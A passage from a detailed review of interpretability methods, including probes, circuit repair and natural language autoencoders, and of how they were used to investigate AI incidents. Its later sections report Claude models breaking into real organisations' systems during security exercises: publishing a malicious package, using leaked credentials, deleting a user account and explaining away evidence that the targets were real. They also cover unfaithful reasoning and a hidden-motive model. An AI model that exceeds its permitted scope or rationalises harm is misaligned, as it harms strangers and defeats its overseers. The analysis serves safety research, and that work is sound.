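The most serious gap concerns attention. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original run, so a graph can show that an attention head brought information forward from a token but not why it attended to that token. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model correctly answers B to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

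This limits what a graph could reveal about the ticket error. If the model had misunderstood the question, features for children might be active where the question says "adults". If it had settled on 41 in advance, features for 41 might appear before the sum. But if an attention head had picked up the wrong price, the graph would show "12" feeding into "12", which the investigator already knew. The gap also affects the cosine example, where the researchers can't explain why the model attended to the user's answer.

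Error nodes can hide how a model reached its output. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The replacement has the most trouble reproducing the model's computation on unusual inputs like this one, which may also be the inputs on which models often fail.

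A deeper objection is that the corrected replacement matches the original model's output by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether they do by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions). The differences grew with each further layer, and the predicted sizes of the effects became especially unreliable. An explanation that runs through many layers is therefore weaker than one with a single short link.

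They respond by testing each explanation in the original model, which does provide evidence. When they switched off one feature and measured the change in another, the graphs' influence scores ranked the effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. The tests of individual explanations are easier to pass. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different layers, used the one with the largest effect, and checked only whether the result moved in the expected direction. The changes in output in the Karpathy and cosine cases are good evidence that those features mattered, but not that the graph contains every step.

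### Describing a graph automatically

Reading a graph takes an expert a long time, which makes the method impractical for thousands of failures. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the work for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It identifies the important neurons in the model itself with a form of relevance propagation, then records which input tokens activated each neuron and which output tokens the neuron promoted or suppressed. It groups neurons with similar records, and a language model describes each group.

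A second model uses each description to predict the group's behaviour on each token, and the description's score is the correlation between those predictions and the measurements. On eight groups that people had selected in the Dallas example, the program's descriptions of what activated the neurons averaged 0.774, against 0.779 for a human expert's. For effects on the output, the program scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648. The program had an advantage because it wrote 20 descriptions of each group and kept the one with the best score.

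Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to study a harmful error. A user in a hurry complains of "ridiculous" advice and says they have five pills left over from breakfast and can't remember which to take next. The model sometimes recommends taking all five. The researchers switched off each group of neurons or doubled its activity, generated 50 responses each time, and had a judge model count the harmful ones. Without these changes, 28% of responses were harmful.

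| Automatic label | Neurons | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |

The group labelled "pills safety redirect" responds to the word "pills" and seems to steer the model towards a safe reply. The word "ridiculous" activates the second group, which has the opposite effect. Arora and colleagues used about 150 rewordings of the prompt, which produced harmful advice at very different rates. Harmful advice was less common when the first group had more influence (a correlation of −0.70) and more common when the second group did (0.71). The interventions and the rewordings support the same diagnosis, which makes it more convincing than either would alone.

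The third group shows why the labels need checking. Arora and colleagues found that its neurons act mostly at the last token before the reply, and think that they help the model follow instructions in general. If so, switching them off prevents harmful advice by making the model less responsive to the request, and the group's name wrongly suggests that the model gives bad advice because it thinks about urgent medication. Strong interventions can also damage the output. With the "pills safety redirect" neurons off, 21% of responses were incoherent, compared with 5% normally.

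### Detecting bad reasoning from graphs

Another way to avoid reading graphs is to train a program to recognise the ones associated with errors. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) introduced one such method, CRV. It builds an attribution graph for each step of a reasoning trace and reduces the graph's structure to a fixed list of numbers, called a fingerprint. A classifier uses the fingerprint to predict whether the step is correct. A process reward model makes a similar prediction from the text. Because CRV uses the graph instead, it can in principle catch an error in a step that reads well.

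Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, instead use graphs to test whether a trace reflects how the model reached its answer. In each sentence, their detector picks out a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It traces a small graph from those tokens and condenses it into a list of numbers. It makes a second list from the activations at the 15th layer to represent the sentence's written content. The detector then measures how far the two sets of lists differ over the whole trace, including how the sentences relate to one another, and flags the trace as unfaithful if the difference is above a threshold.

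They tested it on traces from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in four subjects. The table gives accuracy and then F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method flagged.

| Dataset | Judge model | CRV | Shen and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 52.9 / 59.4 | Out of memory | 69.0 / 60.8 |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 61.1 / 67.3 | 68.0 / 66.7 | 78.0 / 71.5 |
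| AQuA (maths) | 73.7 / 70.3 | 63.0 / 62.8 | 77.0 / 72.8 |
| HLE (biology) | 70.2 / 69.2 | Out of memory | 78.0 / 79.7 |

The detector had the best accuracy and F1 on all four datasets, but its F1 beat the judge model's by only 1.4 points on LogicQA and 2.5 on AQuA. CRV was at a disadvantage because its designers built it to find incorrect steps. It ran out of memory on two datasets because it traces every token, whereas the newer detector traced less than 40% as many. All the accuracies for the two graph-based methods are whole percentages, but most of the others are not, so the test cases may have differed between methods.

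It is less clear what the detector detects. People labelled the traces faithful or unfaithful from visible signs, such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. A high score therefore means that the detector agrees with human readers, so Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against using human judgement to measure faithfulness applies here too. Shen and colleagues also trained the detector to produce large distances for traces labelled unfaithful, so a large distance isn't independent evidence that the trace and the computation differ. Detectors trained on one subject sometimes worked well on another, but most of those transferred to or from maths lost more than half their F1 score.

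### Repairing a circuit

If a few components cause an error, changing only those should correct it without affecting anything else. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RESCUE* on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They collected maths problems that each model got wrong and had another language model correct the solutions with as few changes as possible. They then searched for a small set of MLP units (single rows of the weight matrices) that they could switch off to make the model produce the corrected solutions while still solving the problems it already got right.

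Next they refined the set by reinforcement learning. The model generated several solutions with the chosen units off, and the program adjusted its choice of units to favour better solutions. It then switched units back on wherever this did no harm. Finally, the researchers retrained the weights of the remaining units and left the rest of the model unchanged.

On a mixed set of failures, switching off 1.49% of the units in Qwen raised accuracy from 0% to 50.5%. In Llama, switching off 1.40% raised it from 6.0% to 69.0%. Retraining those units brought accuracy to 53.5% in Qwen and 75.5% in Llama. The results on standard tests are more informative, because these scores cover the whole repair set and the researchers had assigned three quarters of it to training. The table compares RESCUE with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training small added matrices. "Other abilities" is the average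 over eight further benchmarks.

| Model and test | Original | LoRA | RESCUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, grade-school maths | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school maths | 73% | 50% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other abilities | 62.4% | 56.6% | 61.2% |

LoRA achieved most of the improvement on Qwen without locating the source of the errors, so much of the benefit may come from training on corrected solutions. On Llama, LoRA made the model much worse, which could partly reflect a poor choice of training settings. RESCUE's advantage on Llama is still useful in practice because it corrected errors with little damage to other abilities.

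Liu and colleagues define an error circuit as a set of units whose suppression corrects failures, and they searched for units that fit this definition. A successful repair therefore doesn't show that they found the cause of the failures. Suppressing the units may have removed a faulty calculation, or it may have led the model to use a different method that happens to work.

Liu and colleagues offer two replies. First, they started from ten random sets of units of the same size, put them through the same optimisation, and switched them off. Average accuracy stayed between 0% and 13.5%, compared with 90% to 95% for the circuits RESCUE had found, so the choice of units matters. Second, they took circuits found for specific kinds of mistake, such as losing track of a changing quantity, and tested them on reworded versions of the same problems. Switching off the circuits helped in all ten cases.

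Switching off the circuits improved accuracy less on the reworded problems than on the originals. Qwen's average gain fell from 87 percentage points to 15, and Llama's fell from 75 to 46. If a circuit contained the faulty reasoning itself, rewording the problem should have made less difference. At least in Qwen, much of the effect seems to depend on how the question is phrased.

The medical results raise a similar doubt. RESCUE raised Qwen's accuracy on a set of failed exam questions from 3.0% to 78.5%, but accuracy on the full exam benchmark rose only from 59% to 60%. Llama's accuracy rose from 0% to 81.0% on its failed questions but stayed at 59% on the benchmark. Medical questions may have less in common than maths problems, so that correcting one fact doesn't help the model answer other questions. To show that a circuit is a recurring cause of error, researchers could use its activity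 to predict which new questions the model will get wrong, before they make any repair.

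## Reading internal states with probes and text descriptions

Researchers can predict from a model's activations that its answer will be wrong without first finding the circuit responsible for the error. One way is to train a probe, a simple classifier like those Cox and colleagues used to predict a model's answers before it began reasoning. A probe measures only the property it was trained on, so researchers have also built tools that describe an activation in ordinary words.

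### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for wrong answers, researchers run a model on questions with known answers and save its activations at one layer and one token position, often the last token of the trace. They label each activation 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. A linear probe then learns a weight for every number in the activation:

p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a new activation lies along it.

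The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one. Cox and colleagues reported the same measure as AUC. The AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms to expect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a probe flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It flags 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones.

A high AUROC can be misleading. An activation may contain thousands of numbers, so if there are only a hundred training examples, some direction will separate the right answers from the wrong ones by chance. Researchers therefore test probes on new questions. They can also shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If the AUROC is still well above 0.5 with shuffled labels, the procedure is inflating the scores.

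Another control is a text-only baseline, a classifier that receives the written words instead of the activations. If it does as well as the probe, the activations add nothing beyond the text. Researchers should also test the probe on a different kind of task, because a probe trained on maths may have learned to recognise difficult geometry questions rather than mistakes.

Even a probe that passes all these tests may be reading a signal that the model doesn't use. In the ticket example, a model might often fail when a question lists two prices. A probe could then predict failure by detecting from the activations that there were two prices, even if nothing in the network represented the answer as wrong. Only a counterfactual test can show whether a signal affects the output.

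### Predicting failure from the first step

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on nine open models, using each model's answers to 100 maths problems. For their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, they compared the probe with other ways of predicting a wrong answer.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the whole trace | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five attempts | 0.823 |
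| Probe on the first step only | 0.787 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.674 |
| Words of the first step | 0.590 |

The probe could therefore predict failure after a single step, and did so much better than a classifier that used the words of that step. The model's own confidence ratings were less helpful, averaging 4.87 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones on a scale from 1 to 5. In 65% of wrong traces, the model rated its confidence at 4 or 5 while the probe's error score was above 0.5. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors but conceal them.

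The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. An average rating of 4.55 requires at least three quarters of the ratings to be 4 or 5, so the 65% mostly reflects how often the probe flagged a wrong trace. The first-step score comes from only 89 traces, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.634 to 0.840, so the true advantage over the text classifier could be small. On the same 89 traces, the probe scored 0.800 for the whole trace, below the 0.953 in the main comparison.

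The text classifier was also a weak baseline. It counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, so it can't check whether a step is correct. It received only the first step, whereas the activations also carried information about the question, so the probe may have done better partly by detecting hard problems. A language model given both the question and the first step would have been a fairer comparison.

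Yuan and colleagues checked whether problem difficulty explained the signal by generating five traces for each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong traces of the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B produced both right and wrong traces for 18 problems, and the average error score was 0.481 for wrong traces and 0.278 for right ones. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B showed similar differences, but the difference almost disappeared in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and was slightly reversed in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the whole signal in at least some models. However, this check appears to have used whole traces, so the first-step signal could still mostly reflect difficulty.

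Probes on five of the nine models had an AUROC above 0.9 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The researchers tested only two of those five on separate problems, and the score for one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell from 0.918 to 0.724. They had also used the same cross-validation to choose the best layer, which tends to inflate the score, and they report no shuffled-label control to measure the inflation.

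Probes trained on maths barely beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, scoring 0.54 and 0.55 for the two models tested. If these models had a general internal signal that an answer was wrong, the probes should have done better.

### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the probe to improve accuracy. One method was steering, in which they subtracted the probe's direction from the activations while the model was writing:

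h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. An α of 1 removes the signal, and a higher α reverses it.

They also generated several traces and kept the one with the lowest error score, asked the model to revise its answers, and copied activations from correct traces into new attempts. The table lists accuracy for the usual alternative first, then for the intervention.

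| Intervention | Compared with | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, at its best strength | No steering | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Probe picks one of 12 traces | Majority vote of the 12 | 75% → 62% | 75% → 70% |
| Model revises every answer | No revision | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Activations from a correct trace | No patching | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |

None of these meaningfully improved accuracy. The strength that helped the larger model most lowered the smaller model's accuracy by six points. For about 90% of problems, at least one of the 12 traces was right, but the probe was poor at identifying it. Even when the researchers requested revisions only for answers they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just one point.

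They describe the signal as "diagnostic, not causal" and compare it to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. They regard the patching result as the strongest evidence for this, but copying a whole activation also transfers all the other information in it, such as which step the model had reached. If the output then becomes incoherent, the incoherence may be unrelated to the error signal.

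Subtracting only the error direction is a more specific test. In the patching experiment, this left the smaller model at 65% and raised the larger one from 33% to 47%, a gain the researchers don't discuss. The larger model's figures in that experiment are all consistent with a sample of 15 problems, so the gain may be only two problems. These interventions were of little use, but the results don't rule out the signal having some effect on the output.

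### Detecting an error without explaining it

In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the model has to work out the weekly total. The model correctly calculates 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. It rates its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe gives an error score of 0.932.

The probe has correctly detected a wrong answer, but its score doesn't show that the mistake was the 30, which a person reading the trace would find in seconds. The score also doesn't show why the model used 30. The model may have confused a week with a month or copied a pattern from similar problems in its training data.

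Probes for more specific properties would be more useful for explaining an error. In the ticket example, a probe for whether the model represented the customers as children could help test whether it had misunderstood the question. A probe for the total could show whether 41 was already present before the sum. Each probe would need its own training data and controls, and the investigator would have to think of the possible explanation first.

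A general error probe is better suited to choosing which answers to investigate when there is no answer key. It might also narrow the search within a trace. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the scores of right and wrong traces grew from 0.11 to 0.38 during the reasoning, so a point where one trace's score rises sharply would be a sensible place to start resampling. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap was already widest after the first step.

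### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, without anyone having to specify what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built NLAs for three Claude models.

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

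FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and h̄ is the average of all the activations. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to read a piece of text and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where it stopped. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation, and trained the reconstructor on the same descriptions. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

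This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code that hides information in the wording. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. The summaries from Opus may have introduced a subtler problem by training the verbaliser to write what another model would predict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they did not study this carefully.

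### Testing the descriptions

The researchers tested whether the descriptions contained facts that should be present in an activation, such as a user's occupation when the conversation made it clear. The descriptions became more informative during training, though on one of the five tests the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original conversation would probably also do well on these tests, so they can't show that the NLA reveals anything hidden.

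For stronger evidence, the researchers edited descriptions and measured the effect on the model's output. In one prompt, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, included a formula that rewarded even numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions that mentioned the reward. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

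This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model used, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

NLAs have also helped to explain errors. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used that result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the question. This resembles the third account of the ticket error, except that here the answer the model reached in advance was correct.

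The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive the user. Someone who read only that description could have drawn a much more alarming conclusion.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native speaker of that language, long before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they found such examples in the training data.

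### Invented details and missed thoughts

NLA descriptions often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. In one example, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about a carrot. The description correctly indicated that the model planned to end with "rabbit", but it also quoted a line that was not in the prompt, about wearing a white jacket.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the original texts to find out which claims were most reliable. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test individual claims reliably. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

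These checks work only for claims about the text. If the claim is that the model suspects a trick, there is nothing to compare it with. The verbaliser may also add its own inferences. Given an activation that represents a user complaining about ticket prices, it could describe the model as sympathetic only because sympathy would be plausible. A linear probe is less prone to this because it only calculates a weighted sum.

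NLAs can also miss things. In a safety test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but NLA descriptions of the tokens right next to that remark did not mention the suspicion. What an NLA reveals also depends on the layer. In a Claude model trained to have a hidden motive, an NLA at a layer just before the middle of the network revealed terms related to the motive, while one at a later layer did not.

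The researchers used that model to test whether NLAs help with an investigation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without the NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The compute NLAs require also limits their use. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many agent logs are longer than that, so an investigator has to choose which parts to examine and may miss the important one.

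### Scoring single words

The template lens, or T-lens, is a simpler tool that scores an activation against one word at a time. Anthropic describes it in an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. For the word "simulation", for example, researchers would average the activations just before that word in a large collection of text. The T-lens then measures how strongly a new activation resembles this average.

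A high score for "simulation" doesn't show whether the model believes it is in one, since the word appears in both "this is a simulation" and "this is not a simulation". NLA descriptions can express that difference, but they can also contain made-up details. Anthropic therefore uses both methods and treats agreement between them as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded a concept, though agreement doesn't show that the concept influenced what the model did. Anthropic's investigators trust reasoning traces and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

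"Lens" is a loose term for tools that turn activations into something people can read, usually a list of likely words. One example is the Jacobian lens, which is based on how small changes in an activation affect later parts of the network, averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average. Their new version mostly discards these positions and more reliably reveals the intermediate values that a model uses in its reasoning. A lens may therefore fail to show a concept because of how the lens was built.

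### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

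One of Lindsey's reasons is the decline in monitorability that AISI also reported. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers need to find out why and explain it in terms the public can understand.

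NLAs can do only part of this work for now. Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, and its researchers try to corroborate NLA findings with other methods before fully trusting them. An investigator studying a single incident needs far fewer descriptions and has time to test each one by editing the transcript and rerunning the model.

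## Investigations of real incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. In these security tests, an AI agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

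According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside company's test environment had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models' reasoning traces had regularly described the internet as a simulation, so the company concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew this explanation. The company now thought it had been wrong to base such strong claims about Claude's beliefs solely on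 what Claude said it believed.

The new diagnosis has two parts. Anthropic calls the first biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

If a model writes in its reasoning trace that the internet it is using is a simulation, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have made an honest mistake and acted on it, its commitment to the task may have influenced the conclusion, or the conclusion may have had little effect on what it did. If the mistake was honest, stronger evidence that the internet is real should change both what the model writes and how it acts.

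### What Mythos 5 wrote

Anthropic investigated mainly by reading the trace alongside the model's actions. Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 of about 1,880, and between actions 60 and 69 it decided to publish the package. At action 81, it wrote that the library's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it acknowledged that publishing the package in the real library would be wrong, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

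To test whether the evidence justified this reading, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original trace, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only three of its actions (1%), described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

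So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but the gap between 1% and 79% overstates its bias. The separate instances were answering a direct question, whereas the original model often had no occasion to comment. The original model also had a legitimate reason to expect a simulation, because its prompt had told it that it had no internet access, while the separate instances saw only the tool output.

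Mythos 5's failure to systematically test whether the systems it found on the internet were real is harder to excuse. It ran no such test even when its plan led it to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic also found five places where the model responded to signs that the systems were real by noting that its next step would work either way. None of those steps was harmful in itself, so the responses suggest a lack of interest in the question rather than a decision to hurt anyone.

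A reasoning trace can leave out influences on the model, as the hint experiments showed, so Anthropic looked for other evidence of how Mythos 5 had interpreted its situation.

### What it answered when questioned

Investigators can question a model about a finished run. They cut off the transcript at a chosen action, add a question as if a person had interrupted, and sample the model's answer. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 transcript, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems.

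Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250, then almost to zero after compaction, in which software replaces a long transcript with a summary. It was still near zero when the model published the package, and rose to about 40% after a second compaction.

Mythos 5 was therefore most likely to admit the risk around the time it chose its plan, which is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake. But the jump after the second compaction suggests its answers depended on the wording of a summary as well as on the evidence.

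The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% normally). Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with people. The offer of privacy may instead have suggested to the model that there was something to confess.

When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it took back the concession and insisted that everything was a simulation. It stopped or scaled back its plans in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. This is hard to explain by a general tendency to agree with the questioner, because the challenge implied that the model should stop.

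The model often answered a vague question such as "What's going on?" differently from a direct question about the internet. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed. They don't show which answer was honest, or whether the model had a stable belief to report.

### Changing the evidence

To avoid relying on the model's own reports, the researchers edited the transcript and resampled. They chose action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. At each point, they added signs that the systems were real or signs that they were fake, then let the model continue for five turns.

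At action 67, signs of reality increased how often the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, with no significant difference between the versions.

This is the most direct evidence against the July account. If the model had attacked only because it believed the internet was a simulation, it should have attacked less when it doubted this. A more charitable reading is that the 88% includes hedged remarks, and a model can write that a target might be real while still considering a simulation more likely. In one run, Mythos 5 wrote that it was looking at either the real library or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". On this reading, its reasoning was more sincere, but its conduct was still reckless because it took a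 serious risk of harming strangers.

The model's behavior depended at least partly on whether its targets appeared to be real. In another test, the researchers added a line to a tool output explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

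Anthropic suspected that the model was continuing partly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and 40% when three did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the internal research model and Claude Opus 4.7, the models in two of the other incidents.

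The editing may have exaggerated the effect. If the turns after the reminder came from the original run, Mythos 5 wrote them without seeing the reminder. The edited transcript would then show a model ignoring an instruction, which could encourage Mythos 5 to keep ignoring it. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with resampling in general, since a transcript already full of harmful actions may lead to more of them. In the longer continuations, another Claude model also had to invent the tool outputs, which can't perfectly match the original environment.

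### Signs of doubt in the activations

For its fourth method, Anthropic compared the model's words with its activations, using NLAs and the T-lens. Mythos 5 referred explicitly to a simulation in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. For example, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the NLA description referred to a real one.

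The T-lens gave a weaker hint. Scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

Mythos 5 may have had doubts that it didn't write down, but there are more innocent explanations. NLAs invent details, and "real" in a description may mean only that a page looked and worked like the genuine one. The tool outputs also contained the addresses and certificates of real services, which would probably leave traces in the activations even if the model never concluded that the environment was real. Anthropic gives no baseline for the 19%, such as how often NLAs describe a simulated environment as real.

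The researchers also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment a simulation. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these descriptions may just be accurate summaries of the text, since the model was arguing that it was in a simulation and would probably have gone on with the task. The company considers the NLA and T-lens results inconclusive on their own.

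### The model that stopped

An internal research model, which Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5, left a more reassuring trace. The test environment automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet and used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether it was real. The model wrongly concluded that it was in a replica, attacked neighbouring systems and got into one of them. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

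The model stopped in the original trace, but when the researchers resampled from the moment it recognised that it was harming someone and allowed up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. Someone reading only the original trace might wrongly conclude that the model stops once it realises it is doing harm.

How reassuring 5.5% is depends on whether one decision to continue makes the next more likely. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of a stop within 20 stretches would be

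1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 0.68

If the decisions were strongly correlated, the model might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

In a further edit, the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and the model never stopped. They also wrote the beginning of its next thought. The model always stopped when they wrote that the situation was real, and never when they wrote that the internet was a simulation. After a neutral opening, it stopped in 14% of runs, so part of the effect came from interfering with its thoughts. Recognising a real company therefore contributed to the original decision, though it usually wasn't enough to make the model stop.

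This model also showed signs of bias. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real during its long deliberation, while a separate instance labelled 66% of it as real. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5 because the original model was debating the question, although the separate instance again lacked the context. Replaying the deliberation led to the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

When questioned, the model at least partly conceded its bias in every response. But the question in the exchange Anthropic published had already described how the model accepted one kind of evidence and explained away the other, which made the bias hard to deny.

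### A mistaken belief about permission

Claude Opus 4.7 reached a similar result through different reasoning. After failing to find its flag, it found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded the company's user data and deleted a user account. It wrote in its reasoning trace that the website and its users were real, but treated them as part of the exercise.

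When asked, Opus 4.7 said the company was real in 89% of its answers, but in 75% it also said it had permission to access the system. These answers suggest a way to test whether it attacked because it thought it had permission. If so, a sign that access was forbidden should change its behavior a lot, while further proof that the company was real should change it little.

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model accessed the company's system |
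|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

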